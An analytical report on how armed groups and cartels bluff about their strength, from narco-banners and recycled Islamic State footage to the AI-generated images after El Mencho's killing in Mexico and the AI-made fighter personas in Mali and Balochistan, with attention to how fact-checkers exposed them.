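A written threat can be much easier to make than a video. Mexican criminal groups have long left messages on banners and signs in public places, sometimes beside bodies. Researchers call these narco-messages. In *Narco-Messages*, Phillips and Ríos collected about 1,800 of them from 2007 to 2010 by searching Google, local newspapers and crime blogs. They then looked at which of Mexico's nearly 2,500 municipalities had at least one message in a given year.

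Messages were most clearly linked to competition, with each additional criminal group in a municipality almost tripling the odds of a message. Where the researchers could identify an audience, 983 messages were aimed at rivals, 258 at the authorities and 258 at the public. Government violence against criminals predicted messages aimed at the authorities but not messages in general. Municipalities where a journalist had been killed were almost four times as likely as others to have a message addressed to the public. Phillips and Ríos suspect that the killings and the messages both arise from a struggle over information. Johnson's *Criminal Communication* later assembled a larger collection of 5,771 messages from 2006 to 2012.

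These counts cannot show whether the senders could act on their threats. One of Phillips and Ríos's examples shows why a group might make threats it could not carry out. After Mexican marines killed the cartel leader Arturo Beltrán Leyva in 2009, a message at a nearby kindergarten warned the authorities of a counterattack. The message could suggest that the organisation had survived him, whether it came from his followers or from somebody using their name.

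Hundreds of threats in Colombia have carried the signature of the Águilas Negras, a criminal band whose strength is disputed. IGCC's *Threats as a Tool of Criminal Governance* notes that recipients can hardly ignore these threats. Once people fear a name, anyone who signs with it can draw on some of that fear without being as strong as the name suggests.

Social media made such messages easier to multiply. Crisis Group's *Fear, Lies and Lucre* (2024) describes Mexican groups using platforms to show off their military capacity and threaten rivals. In 2021 the United Cartels, an alliance fighting the CJNG in Michoacán, claimed to run several Facebook pages that reposted one another's material, so one message could seem to come from several sources. The CJNG used a dead rival's Instagram account, which it said it had taken over, to warn others. Crisis Group also found that it was often hard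 to tell cartel accounts from those of anonymous citizens reporting on crime. But these groups seldom try to go viral or reach huge audiences with their propaganda.

### Old footage

Groups that have no convoy to film can reuse footage of somebody else's, or old footage of their own. Mexican criminal groups and jihadists have done this for years. Milton (2018), in *Down, but Not Out*, cites a report on the Islamic State of Iraq, the Islamic State's predecessor. The group's propaganda declined sharply in volume and quality in 2007 and 2008, and during that period it presented old video, and attacks by other organisations, as its own.

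*Branding a Caliphate in Decline* (Nanninga, 2019) found that the Islamic State, which began losing territory in 2015, increasingly used old footage and computer-generated imagery in its official videos between July 2015 and June 2018. Milton noticed that some pictures in the group's photo reports seemed to be stills from its videos, which would have let it get more than one release out of a single recording.

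In both periods, the group relied on old material when it was weak. Reuse does not prove weakness, since a successful group may also reuse its best scenes, but a sudden increase is a reason to investigate whether something has happened to the group's camera crews.

### Claiming other people's attacks

A group can also take credit for violence it did not commit. *Lying About Terrorism* (Kearns, Conlon and Young, 2014) identifies four kinds of lie. A group may falsely claim an attack, carry one out and blame a rival (a false flag), blame a rival for an attack that neither is known to have committed, or commit an attack and say nothing. The false claim most directly inflates a group's apparent strength. *Terrorists Strategically Avoid Credit for Attacks* (American University, 2014), a summary of the research, explains that a group may make a false claim because it wants its enemies to see it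 as a credible threat, lacks the power it is trying to display, or wants to deny a rival the credit.

Groups usually stay silent about attacks rather than exaggerate their role in them. According to American University, groups claimed 12.4 per cent of terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2011, compared with 61 per cent in the 1970s. *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (Abrahms and Conrad, 2016) found that groups claimed about one in seven attacks between 1970 and 2011. Small Wars Journal's *Claimed or Unclaimed* (2026) puts the share at 8 to 13 per cent a year from 2018 to 2022. The share rose in 2023 and 2024, largely because of Hamas, Hezbollah and other groups fighting Israel and the United States.

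These percentages count both true and false claims, so they show only the maximum share of attacks that groups could have falsely claimed. If about one attack in eight is claimed, at most one in eight can be falsely claimed.

Abrahms and Conrad found that groups were less likely to claim attacks on civilians, which can strengthen the enemy's resolve and cost the group popular support. Groups were more likely to claim attacks on military targets, and those attacks were also more likely to draw competing claims. If two groups both say they acted alone, at least one claim is false. False claims are therefore likely to be most common where an attack would bring prestige and rival groups are competing for it.

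Groups avoid claiming attacks, truthfully or falsely, when the credit would hurt them. Small Wars Journal mentions the risk of retaliation, the loss of supporters, and foreign sponsors who want to be able to deny involvement. When Mexican media reported that the CJNG had used explosive drones near Aguililla, a purported member blamed the United Cartels, according to Crisis Group. The purported member turned down credit that would have made the cartel look formidable.

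*When to Take Credit for Terrorism* (Kearns, 2021) examined attacks in 160 countries between 1998 and 2016 and found that more deaths made groups more likely to claim an attack, even when the victims were civilians. A group that would rather not claim a small attack on civilians may see some value in claiming a notorious one.

Groups also differ greatly in the share of their attacks they claim. Small Wars Journal reports that the Baloch Liberation Army, a separatist group in Pakistan, claimed 86.1 per cent of its attacks, and the rival Baloch Liberation Front 95.1 per cent. The Islamic State's Afghan branch claimed 51.2 per cent and al-Shabaab, al-Qaida's affiliate in Somalia, 37.9 per cent. Some of this gap may come from how analysts attribute attacks. If they attribute attacks to the Baloch groups mainly when those groups claim them, the groups' claim rates will be high almost by definition.

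Some of the Islamic State's claims of responsibility are hard to classify as simply true or false. In 2017 it claimed involvement in a mass shooting in Las Vegas, but the FBI dismissed any link, according to The Cipher Brief. In November 2018 it called a man who had stabbed passers-by in Melbourne one of its fighters, but its own newsletter disavowed the claim a few days later, according to HSToday. An analyst told The Independent that the group was very likely to take credit if it saw any sign that an attacker had acted in solidarity with it, even without an operational link. Such a claim may exaggerate the group's reach even when the attacker did support it.

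The Independent added that outright inventions would expose the group to accusations of lying and weaken the credibility that makes its claims useful. Small Wars Journal argues that a prompt claim is hard for impostors to fake convincingly, because the real attackers know about the operation before anyone else does.

Inflated casualty figures are harder to expose than false claims of responsibility, because the group did carry out the attack and only the number is false. Checking the 2,529 casualties that the Islamic State's Amaq outlet claimed for six months of 2026 would mean examining hundreds of incidents in several countries. The army that suffered the losses may know the true number, but it has reasons to understate it, so its denial does not prove the claim false.

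### Counting the Islamic State's output

Publishing constantly can make a group look strong. The Islamic State released 772 official videos, about 156 hours of material, in the three years that Nanninga studied. Al-Qaida's media arm released 97 in 2007, its most productive year.

The Islamic State released fewer videos as it lost more than 95 per cent of its territory, with 526 in the first year, 151 in the second and 95 in the third. Milton counted more than 13,000 videos, photo reports and single pictures, and found that releases fell from 754 in August 2015 to 44 in June 2018. In early 2015 just over half the releases dealt with something other than fighting, such as government or religious life, but by early 2018 only 15 per cent did.

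Physical losses were part of the reason the Islamic State published less. Nanninga reports that the media office around Mosul produced about five videos a month until French aircraft reportedly bombed its headquarters in January 2016, and only one the following month. Milton reports that the group announced the deaths of about 100 media workers between mid-2015 and mid-2018. But he warns that output is an uncertain guide to strength, because the group may have chosen to publish less to attract less attention while it was in trouble.

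The Islamic State also kept publishing much more than its shrinking territory would suggest. According to figures from the information company IHS Markit, reported by IT-Online, the group's monthly output fell by 62 per cent during 2017, from 1,316 items to 495, while its territory shrank by 89 per cent. At the end of the year it was publishing more than three times as much per square kilometre as at the start. In the final year of Nanninga's data, the group had almost no territory left but released nearly as many videos as al-Qaida had in 2007.

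War on the Rocks describes a steady decline in volume of about 5 per cent a month from February to September 2017, then a fall of more than half by October, when the group lost Raqqa, its Syrian stronghold. Anyone judging the group by volume alone would have thought it was weakening gradually until that sudden drop.

As the group lost its territory in Iraq and Syria, it also gave more publicity to branches in places such as Sinai and Afghanistan, and to allied militants who had stormed the Philippine city of Marawi. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, interpreted this as an attempt to still seem powerful. The fighting was real, but it was little evidence of the group's strength in Iraq and Syria.

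### What a forger needed before 2022

Each older method required something a weak group might lack, and each left others a way to discover the exaggeration.

| Method | What the group needed | What could expose the exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| Staged parade | Men, vehicles, weapons and a safe place to film | Knowledge of the group's usual size and of the site |
| Recycled footage | An existing recording that looked right | The original, with its date and place |
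| Banner or written threat | A name that people already feared | Failure to carry out the threat |
| False claim of an attack | A real attack whose authors were unknown or silent | The real attackers, or investigators |
| Inflated casualties | A real attack | Hospital, burial or army records |
| Heavy media output | Camera crews, editors and regular access to events | A fall in new footage |

Before easy-to-use image generators reached a wide public in 2022, groups could already invent scenes with computer graphics, as the Islamic State did in some of its later videos. But this required trained staff, and the Islamic State had lost many of its media workers. Most forgers had to use existing footage and were limited to what it showed.

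A forger still needs a name that frightens people and a way to reach them, but generative AI removes the need for men, trucks, a filming location, a camera crew and an editor. It also removes the need to reuse an earlier recording, which a fact-checker could expose by finding the original.

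## Fabricated destruction: Mexico after the killing of El Mencho

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the Jalisco cartel burned vehicles and blocked roads across much of Mexico, while social media users shared fabricated pictures of a burning airliner and a burning city. Nobody has established who made the pictures.

### The raid and the retaliation

Mexican officials described the operation the next day, and Reuters' *Key events in Mexican operation to capture cartel leader ‘El Mencho’* (2026) sets out their account by date. On Friday 20 February, investigators followed one of Nemesio Oseguera's romantic partners to Tapalpa, a town in Jalisco where he was staying. US intelligence helped confirm his exact location, and six helicopters and extra special forces waited in neighbouring states, according to Fortune (2026). The woman left on Saturday, and Oseguera stayed with his bodyguards.

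Troops surrounded the site before dawn on Sunday. Cartel gunmen opened fire, and Oseguera fled with his inner circle to cabins in the woods. Soldiers found him and two bodyguards there, wounded after a second gunfight. He died in the helicopter taking him to hospital. By then the retaliation had begun, and the crew could not land in Guadalajara, the state capital, so they flew on to Morelia in neighbouring Michoacán.

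UDGTV's *“El Mencho” dies after federal operation in Jalisco* (2026) gives approximate times for the morning's events. At about 9:00 cartel members were burning vehicles and blocking roads in Guadalajara, in the resort of Puerto Vallarta and on the road to Chapala, which runs near Guadalajara airport. At about 9:30 Governor Pablo Lemus declared a code red and cancelled mass events. By 10:00 Michoacán's emergency command centre had recorded at least 20 roadblocks, and the small state of Colima had nine. Reports from Guanajuato, Nayarit, Tamaulipas and Aguascalientes followed by 10:30. At about 12:30 the US State Department told Americans in parts of five states to take shelter.

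The Defence Ministry confirmed Oseguera's death at 1:13 pm, according to El Colegio de México's *La caída de “El Mencho”. Legitimidad y poder en el espacio digital*. For about four hours before that, people in Jalisco could see the retaliation but had no official confirmation that the cartel's leader was dead.

Defence Minister Ricardo Trevilla said on Monday that "El Tuli", a financial operator and one of Oseguera's closest associates, had coordinated the response from El Grullo, another town in Jalisco. According to Mexico News Daily's *The people of Mexico should be very proud of our armed forces*, Trevilla said El Tuli had also offered 20,000 pesos, just over $1,100, for each soldier or National Guard member killed. Soldiers tracked El Tuli down and killed him when he fired at them from a car. If Trevilla was right, the cartel could still organise attacks in the hours after it lost its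 leader.

The cartel killed 25 members of the National Guard in six separate attacks, according to OPB's *Soldiers keep up clash with cartel gunmen* (2026). About 30 suspected criminals died in Jalisco and four in Michoacán, along with a prison guard and an agent of the state prosecutor's office. By Wednesday the death toll had passed 70, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026).

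Even the real violence was hard to count. Security Minister Omar García Harfuch reported 85 roadblocks. Serendipia's *Violence after the death of El Mencho* (2026) repeats his figure but also maps 252 roadblocks in 20 states, citing his ministry and media reports, and does not explain the difference. The government said it had cleared every road by Monday morning.

Killing 25 guardsmen in a day was a sign of the cartel's strength that would be hard to fake. The roadblocks were weaker evidence, since a few men with a hijacked lorry can close a highway. A map that marks 20 states also makes the violence look more widespread than it was, because many municipalities in those states saw none, as Mexico News Daily's *Fake fires, real fear* points out.

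### The airliner and the seized airport

False reports about Guadalajara airport were circulating by late morning. At about 11:30, according to UDGTV, the airport's operator denied that videos showed shootings there and said passengers had panicked but the airport was operating normally under military protection.

The picture of the burning airliner appeared on several platforms that day. Mesa checked a copy from X, noticed the garbled writing on the boarding stairs and saw that the windows did not match those of any airliner in service. He then ran it through Hive Moderation, software that estimates whether an image is AI-generated, and got a score of 93.2 per cent. That score is the software's confidence in its result and does not show how often the software is wrong about pictures of this kind.

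The absence of any such fire is better evidence. Mexico's civil aviation agency said that some international airlines had diverted flights but that the airports were operating normally. The airport's operator, the federal security cabinet and the Jalisco government also denied the reports of chaos there, according to a Canadian Press fact-check. Officials have reasons to play down an attack, but passengers inside the terminal were livestreaming. In *MEXICO PANICO EN EL AEROPUERTO TRAS MUERTE NARCO* (2026), Reuters verified an eyewitness's footage from the airport, which showed people stampeding and smoke rising from burning vehicles outside. An airliner burning on the tarmac would almost certainly have appeared in other people's recordings.

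The false story that gunmen had seized the airport did not depend on a synthetic image. According to Mexico News Daily, several major news outlets reported it, and genuine footage of passengers running seemed to confirm it. Sources differ on what made the passengers run. ZOL FM, a Mexican radio station, reported gunfire two to three kilometres away on the Chapala road, with families running through the terminal and others throwing themselves to the floor. Serendipia attributes a brief stampede to fear spread on social media. Both may have played a part.

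### Puerto Vallarta in flames

The other well-known fake was an aerial view of Puerto Vallarta with fires burning across the city. It was among the most widely shared of the false images that AFP (2026) examined. Cartel members had burned vehicles and vandalised businesses in the resort, but AFP found far less damage than the picture showed.

Whoever made the picture used Google's AI. Some copies still had the logo of Gemini, Google's chatbot and image generator, in the bottom right corner. Somebody had removed the logo from other copies, but Google also puts a hidden watermark that software can detect in the images its generators make. When fact-checkers at the Canadian Press put the picture into Google Lens, an image search tool, it identified the image as made with Google AI. PolitiFact uploaded the picture to Gemini and got the same result.

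Anyone can paste a logo onto a real photograph, so the hidden watermark is stronger evidence than the logo. Gemini's answer and the notice in Lens both come from Google, so they probably amount to a single piece of evidence.

Fact-checkers also found evidence that did not depend on Google. PolitiFact noticed that bright orange flames sat on top of buildings without consuming them, that all the smoke rose in the same direction, and that some cars seemed to be on top of one another. The Canadian Press searched for "Puerto Vallarta church" in Google Earth and found a three-dimensional view that looked much like the picture without the fires. It concluded that the picture was probably generated from that view.

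The Google Earth match helps to explain why the picture was convincing. The picture showed the real streets, church and coastline of a Mexican resort. People who knew the town would have recognised it, and could have taken the accurate background as a sign that the fires were real too.

In July, Google offered an experimental image generator inside Google Earth and withdrew it within a day, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026). The tool cannot have been the source of the Puerto Vallarta picture, which was five months older.

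The picture spread on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and X, with captions in English and Spanish. In a TikTok video from 22 February, a man said that it was "not a scene from a movie" and that the cartel's men were burning cars and shooting random people. Mexico News Daily reported that Yoni Pizer, a Puerto Vallarta homeowner whose car was hijacked and firebombed that day, had told The New York Times that the stories of random killings in the town were untrue.

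### Old footage and political rumours

Some of the false material about that Sunday did not involve AI. One video, supposedly from Mexico, showed a drive down a smoke-filled street past dozens of burnt vehicles. The Canadian Press traced it to Nepal, where protesters had burned hundreds of government vehicles in September 2025. Another video, shared as evidence that President Claudia Sheinbaum had gone into hiding, seemed to show her landing on a navy ship. Sheinbaum said she thought it came from an earlier visit to the port of Guaymas. She had spent the weekend in the northern states of Coahuila and Durango.

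The American commentator Laura Loomer posted that criminal groups had kidnapped Americans in Jalisco, a claim that Serendipia lists among the most viral. The Mexican embassy called it fake news. Other posts claimed that a US agent had caused Oseguera's death and that the Senate had approved US Marines' participation in the operation. The Mexican government denied both claims, according to Mexico Solidarity Media's *People's Mañanera February 25*, an English summary of the president's press conference.

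AI also produced fakes that did not make the cartel look more dangerous, such as pictures posted on 24 February that supposedly showed Oseguera with a social media influencer. The pictures may have embarrassed the influencer, who said the story was false. Payne (2026) examined them in *FAKE Images Of Maria Julissa And 'El Mencho'*, and a detection tool found that Google's AI had generated or edited them.

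If a count of the "fake news" that followed the killing combines the Nepalese street, the president's ship and the influencer with the burning airliner, it measures how much false material people posted, not how far anyone exaggerated the cartel's power.

### How real violence made the fakes believable

Most of the alarming claims were an enlarged version of something true.

| False claim | What was happening |
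|---|---|
| An airliner was burning at Guadalajara airport | Vehicles were burning outside the airport |
| Gunmen had seized the airport | Passengers were running, and there were reports of gunfire a few kilometres away |
| Puerto Vallarta was in flames | Cartel members had burned vehicles and vandalised businesses there |
| The Puerto Vallarta Costco had burned to the ground | Burnt cars stood in the store's car park |
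| The cartel was holding American tourists hostage | The US government had told Americans to take shelter |

Anyone who checked one of these claims would therefore have found some support for it. Live video from the airport showed smoke. Airlines had cancelled flights to Puerto Vallarta, and hotels and governments were telling people to stay indoors. The Canadian Press reported that Canadians in Mexico described scenes similar to the one on the Nepalese street.

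Bayes' rule shows how much this background matters, here with invented numbers. Suppose that a picture like the airliner is 20 times more likely to appear if a plane has really burned than if none has. On a quiet Sunday, a viewer might put the chance that a cartel has burned an airliner at 1 in 1,000, and the picture would raise it to only about 2 per cent. On 22 February, a viewer who had just watched smoke rising over the airport might have started at 1 in 10, and the same picture would have raised the chance to 69 per cent.

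The cartel's record also raised that starting point. Its gunmen had shot down a military helicopter in 2015 and tried to kill García Harfuch in 2020. A gang with no such history could not have made a burning airliner seem plausible, so the forgery is a poor guide to what an unknown group could achieve with the same software.

Slow official confirmation also helped the fabrications spread. Many Mexicans learn about local violence from chat groups and accounts on X, which in some northern border cities tell drivers where criminal convoys are, according to Newsday. These sources are useful because they are faster than the authorities, who took until early afternoon that Sunday to confirm El Mencho's death. By about noon, the University of Guadalajara was asking people not to share unverified information. Frightened residents stayed at home, partly because of what they had seen online.

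Some viewers had doubts, though these did not always last. One man staying near Puerto Vallarta believed everything at first. He told the Associated Press that he was surprised by what looked like steady drone footage of explosions and fires, because he expected recordings from the first moments of chaos to be shakier.

### How much false material there was

AFP's fact-checkers in Mexico analysed a dozen false images and videos about the operation and its aftermath, and found that users had shared them more than 38,500 times in total. Reuters journalists reviewed false images of the airport, the plane and Puerto Vallarta, which users had shared tens of thousands of times, according to Gottesdiener and Eschenbacher. The two counts probably overlap, so adding them together would count some shares twice.

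Fact-checkers tend to pick items because they are already popular, so the dozen fakes AFP checked cannot show how widely a typical one spread. Share counts don't measure how many people saw a fake, because one share may reach nobody or a hundred thousand people. Some people also share a fake to warn others about it. Public counts miss pictures that people save and send through private chat groups.

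The broadest figures come from the Tecnológico de Monterrey, a private university, and officials presented them at the president's press conference on Wednesday 25 February. The total was 200 to 500 false or misleading posts since the operation, and 20 to 30 of them had more than 100,000 views. Between 35 and 40 per cent of the posts lacked context, at least 25 per cent were misleading, and nearly 25 per cent were fabricated or manipulated with AI.

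Those percentages imply that generative AI produced at most a quarter of the 200 to 500 posts, or 50 to 125, and possibly fewer, because the category also includes fabrications made without AI. More posts were merely out of context, like the street in Nepal. Either AI was a minor part of the false material, or it supplied a small number of very popular items. The figures don't show which, because they don't break down views by type of post. The 20 to 30 most popular posts must have had at least two million views between them, but if most of those were views of old videos, the synthetic images mattered less than their fame suggests.

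The university's total is also uncertain by a factor of two and a half, and the categories add up to 85 to 90 per cent, with the rest unexplained. The line between "misleading" and "out of context" is a matter of judgement.

The government that presented the data had an interest in the result, because it had just lost 25 guardsmen and wanted the public to believe that the operation had succeeded and that liars had misrepresented it. According to Mexico Solidarity Media's summary of the same press conference, officials said it was false that organised crime had threatened or attacked civilians. But attackers had hijacked and burned Pizer's car, and the authorities' own toll on Monday included a dead bystander. The officials may have meant that the cartel had not set out to massacre civilians, but the denial as summarised went too far, which is a reason to treat the government's other labels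 with some care.

Other reports of the scale are harder to check. Serendipia reports that about 500 automated accounts amplified messages from at least three profiles, posting almost simultaneously, repeating the same images and phrases, and tagging accounts with many followers. It cites "digital analyses" but doesn't say who carried them out. Briefly's *The use of AI and bots' behind the wave of digital disinformation*, an extract from an El País report, also mentions bots, along with AI tools and the influence of the American far right. According to the extract, a media observatory at the Tecnológico de Monterrey documented videos and photographs spreading on Instagram with no stated origin, and it was impossible to tell whether they were new or old. Such material can't be classified properly in a count of fakes.

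### What El Colegio de México looked for

From 1:13 pm on Sunday until 8 pm on Monday, a team at El Colegio de México, a research university, monitored Instagram, TikTok and X for public posts that expressed sympathy or admiration for Oseguera or the cartel, or tried to justify them.

The researchers found posts that mourned Oseguera, used religious language to humanise cartel members, or expressed a wish to belong to the group. One commenter called Oseguera a little angel who had not deserved his fate. Another post showed pickup trucks on a forest road, with a prayer for the protection of the "mafiosos" and a boast about guarding Oseguera's land. Some commenters promised to continue his legacy or avenge him, and others used the rooster emoji and the letters NG, which stand for the cartel.

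The team noted disinformation as a theme but did not analyse it. It collected posts through its members' own accounts in the Mexico City area, so the platforms' recommendations may have shaped what they saw. Collection began with the army's confirmation and missed the morning, when rumours about the airport were already spreading. The team published no totals.

The study is relevant to bluffing mainly because it shows that the cartel had online admirers ready to speak up for it within hours. According to AFP, the same research group had earlier documented more than 100 TikTok accounts devoted to criminal recruitment and propaganda. An admirer with a phone could have made the Puerto Vallarta picture without orders from anyone. But the researchers warned that they could not be certain whether the people posting had any ties to organised crime, because users can remain anonymous.

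### Who made the fakes

Several experts linked the cartel to the false material, but their claims differed. Gottesdiener and Eschenbacher reported that, according to experts, unsuspecting users and in some cases the cartel itself were spreading fake news to make the retaliation seem greater than it was. Jane Esberg of the University of Pennsylvania said that "they" were trying to show that the government had lost control of the country. A cartel account that spread a false image did not necessarily make it, because it could have reposted a stranger's. Esberg and others also cautioned that it is often hard to know for certain which accounts have ties to the cartels.

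Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies organised crime at the Brookings Institution, told the Associated Press it was possible that people tied to the cartel were behind at least some of the disinformation. She also said the images of the supposed airport takeover were probably AI-generated and came from chatbots controlled by the cartel. Mexico News Daily, citing the same interview, reported her first claim more firmly, saying she thought people linked to the cartel were likely involved.

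Felbab-Brown's evidence, as the Associated Press reported it, was that the posts were sophisticated and that the Jalisco cartel has invested more than most in its online presence. The Puerto Vallarta picture makes sophistication less convincing as evidence. It came from a publicly available Google product, some copies still had the logo, and making it would not have required cartel money or specialists. She was speaking about the airport, though, and nobody has identified the tool used to make the airliner image, so she may still be right about that one.

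Alberto Escorcia, a journalist who specialises in social media, told AFP that three groups had spread false information. One was the cartel, "magnifying the chaos", and another was opportunists who used the event to promote Mexican and international political causes. AFP did not describe the third. Its fact-checkers recognised several of the opportunistic accounts from earlier disinformation in Mexico and elsewhere in Latin America. Escorcia received threats after he posted a video about the disinformation on X, but this does not establish who was behind them.

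Political opportunism explains the airliner image at least as well as cartel propaganda does. The X post that Mesa examined began by asking whether the fire would "finally make them accept that drug traffickers are terrorists". A cartel has little reason to argue for that label, which invites harsher treatment from governments. The person who wrote the caption may not have made the picture, but the post shows that people hostile to cartels also had a use for an image that made a cartel look more powerful. Critics of Sheinbaum could present it as proof that the president had lost control, and anyone could post it simply to get attention.

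Both the cartel and its enemies would benefit from a frightening picture, so motive does little to show which of them made it. The coordination that Serendipia describes is also weak evidence of who was responsible. It may show that somebody organised the amplification, but a political network can also run automated accounts.

García Harfuch was more careful than the experts. Asked on Monday about cartel-linked accounts pushing fake news, he said the authorities had identified "various accounts" and would investigate which had direct relationships with an organised crime group. He said others were dedicated to spreading lies but had no established criminal links. The Tecnológico de Monterrey's figures two days later did not cover who had produced the content.

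There is therefore no proof that the Jalisco cartel made, ordered or paid for the airliner image or the Puerto Vallarta image. Accounts close to the cartel could plausibly have shared false material, but the experts and officials who told reporters that they did so did not publicly name the accounts or explain how they had linked them to the group. To prove who made either image, investigators would need evidence such as the image generator's record of the account that requested it, a seized phone, or the first upload and the identity of the person behind it.

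Evidence from later months is more about what cartels can do than about what happened in February. In July, *Cárteles ya usan IA para extorsionar y falsificar identidades en la frontera* (Rodríguez, 2026) described a US National Counterterrorism Center report on criminal organisations that use AI for extortion and to fabricate official documents. That makes it more believable that a cartel could produce a fake airliner, though the tools are so easy to use that few people doubted it. García Harfuch's investigators do not appear to have publicly linked any of the "various accounts" to the cartel.

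## Artificial fighters, posters and news bulletins

The fakes that followed El Mencho's death showed damage that had not happened. Elsewhere, armed groups and their admirers have mostly used generative AI to invent or enhance people, such as fighters who speak for a cause or presenters who read the news. These uses exaggerate a group's support and professionalism more than its firepower.

Some of this material deceives viewers, for instance into believing that an invented man is real, while some only impresses them. A viewer may know that software drew a poster and still conclude that the group behind it is modern, organised and popular.

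Polished videos used to be some evidence that a group had a staffed media office. A supporter with a laptop can now imitate that polish, so viewers who still treat it as evidence will overestimate the group.

### Posters for real attacks

On 25 April 2026 JNIM, al-Qaida's affiliate in the Sahel, attacked several towns in Mali with its ally the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a mainly Tuareg separatist movement from the north. The attackers killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara, and drove the army and its Russian partners, the Africa Corps, out of the town of Kidal. Africanews' *Al-Qaeda-linked armed group JNIM releases propaganda video of Mali attack* (2026) calls the attack the largest by an armed group since 2012. The video shows JNIM's assault on an army camp and airport at Sevaré, in central Mali.

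In June JNIM's official media arm, Az-Zallaqa, used AI-generated posters to announce videos of the April attacks. The Timbuktu Institute, a research centre in Dakar, examined them in *Algorithms at War*, its 9 September 2026 study of generative AI in the Malian conflict. According to Sud Quotidien, a Senegalese newspaper, the posters showed fighters in combat, and several flaws revealed that they were AI-generated. Buildings merged with vegetation, background details dissolved into blotches, and the images looked unnaturally smooth throughout.

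These posters made JNIM look slightly more professional than it was, but they did not mislead viewers about its numbers, weapons or victories. Although the fighters in them never existed, the posters advertised videos of real attacks, and a still from one of those videos would have worked almost as well.

The Timbuktu researchers compared JNIM with the FLA, the Africa Corps and the Malian government, and found that JNIM used generative AI least. They described its use as limited experimentation that could develop further. JNIM had the least need to exaggerate its strength, having just helped to kill a defence minister. That fits the argument that a strong group gains little from forgery, but a lack of skills or religious caution could also explain JNIM's low use.

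Bakary Sambe, the institute's director, is more worried about recruitment. He told Radio France Internationale, in an interview republished by allAfrica, that JNIM could translate its messages into about 15 regional languages and dub them for people who cannot read. This would let the group reach more people without exaggerating anything.

### A fighter who does not exist

Many TikTok accounts share videos of "Azzghim", who appears as a Tuareg fighter and denounces the Africa Corps in fiery language. The Timbuktu researchers concluded that he is an AI creation, extremely realistic but with small flaws. Sud Quotidien mentions pixel anomalies, unnatural body movements, strange colouring and inconsistent sound. Fall's *Un rapport du Timbuktu Institute documente l'usage différencié de l'IA générative* also lists hair that moves incoherently, suspicious cuts and oddly shaped fingers.

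Cuts, odd colours and poor sound are weak evidence of AI on their own, because they are common in edited, compressed and reposted videos. The flaws in the fingers and hair are harder to explain this way. Fall describes the videos as generated or manipulated with AI, which could include altered footage of a real man. Sud Quotidien and allAfrica describe the character as entirely invented. On either account, the videos are not unaltered recordings of a fighter speaking.

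Azzghim adds only one man to the FLA's apparent numbers, but he makes its members look committed. A real fighter who shows his face while insulting the Africa Corps risks capture or death, so his willingness to do it is evidence of commitment. Sud Quotidien notes that nobody can capture or interrogate a fighter who does not physically exist. This protects whoever runs the character, and Azzghim's boldness is therefore no evidence of the members' courage. Viewers who think he is real are deceived about the risk that makes him persuasive.

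Makers can also design characters to suit their audience. The account @asnan831 features a teenage boy whose still images also show signs of AI generation, and the researchers suggest that such a character can reach young people more easily. Africanews reports that several TikTok accounts present AI-generated characters as real people. A viewer could easily conclude that the cause attracts men of different ages and backgrounds, when only a few people may be running all the accounts.

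The accounts also repost one another. One of them, @tawri.n.azawad, has 207,000 followers and only reposts and remixes Azzghim's videos. According to Sud Quotidien, the network creates an illusion of massive grassroots support.

Bayes' rule shows why reposting is effective. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the FLA has wide support among Tuaregs. Suppose also that hearing one Tuareg speak up for it is twice as likely if that support exists as if it does not. Five people who speak up independently multiply the odds of wide support by 32 (2⁵), which should raise the viewer's estimate to 89 per cent. If all five accounts are repeating one source, the odds only double, and the estimate should rise to 33 per cent. A viewer who mistakes the copies for separate voices would therefore reach 89 per cent instead of 33, even if every follower is genuine.

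The 207,000 followers suggest some appetite for the message, but they may live anywhere, and some may follow the account for entertainment or to monitor the separatists. Fall says the network blurs the line between spontaneous popular support and coordinated production. Enthusiasts repost their favourite videos without instructions, so reposting alone does not prove coordination. Members or supporters of the FLA run the accounts unofficially, so the leadership's role is uncertain.

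### The army's larger audience

The other side in Mali used generative AI much more. The Timbuktu Institute found a "state-level, professionalised and systematic adoption" of it by the Africa Corps and the Malian authorities. One TikTok account, @6tm_officiel, publishes AI-generated material celebrating the successes of the Malian army and the Africa Corps. It has more than 436,000 followers, about twice as many as the account that reposts Azzghim. Its video of the recapture of Kidal after the April attacks reached 4.7 million views.

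An individual in Bamako, Mali's capital, runs the account, so its popularity does not prove that the government commissioned the video. But Sud Quotidien presents it as typical of the pro-government content being produced intensively. Sambe told Radio France Internationale that deepfakes and coordinated campaigns after the fighting in Kidal served to make the Africa Corps look good and avoid the appearance of defeat.

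A side that has just lost, whether a government or an insurgent group, has the most reason to bluff. In the April attacks, JNIM could film its victories and needed AI only for posters, while the army's supporters had a defeat to hide. The Islamic State also relied on old footage when it was losing.

States can also bluff more easily than non-state groups. Sambe said that researchers had counted 19 Russian disinformation campaigns in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger since 2018, so the methods and accounts were in place before AI generators improved. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin* (2024) had already described French-language accounts with thousands of followers that supported Russia and the three countries' military governments. Those governments have since tightened control of domestic media and cut off foreign outlets they dislike. A Malian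 viewer therefore has fewer ways to discover that a government victory never happened, which makes a fake less likely to be exposed and more worthwhile.

Some of the state side's propaganda could even make the insurgents look stronger. According to Sambe, Russian paramilitaries used AI to spread claims that France and Ukraine had supported and equipped the attackers at Kidal. These claims excuse the defeat and portray the separatists as foreign agents, but they also imply that two well-armed states are backing JNIM and the FLA.

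### Portraits of real fighters in Balochistan

The Baloch Liberation Army (BLA), a separatist group in south-western Pakistan, attacked at least fourteen places on 31 January 2026. It called the operation Herof, Balochi for "black storm", a name it had also used for a first wave of attacks in August 2024. The violence lasted nearly six days in at least two districts. *Operation Herof-2* (Baloch, 2026) describes a media campaign that began with the attacks and used AI to embellish real events.

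The BLA's leader, Bashir Zaib, announced the operation in a video that showed him riding a motorcycle. A composite picture then placed him and the motorcycle against an AI-generated background. Hakkal, the group's official media arm, released clips of women leading operations inside military installations and fighting in the streets. One of them, Hawa Baloch, addressed viewers from the battlefield holding a rifle. The BLA released a photograph of her, and someone also made an AI-generated portrait. A TikTok user generated a picture of another fighter, Asifa Baloch, and one of the images of her has an AI-generated explosion in the background.

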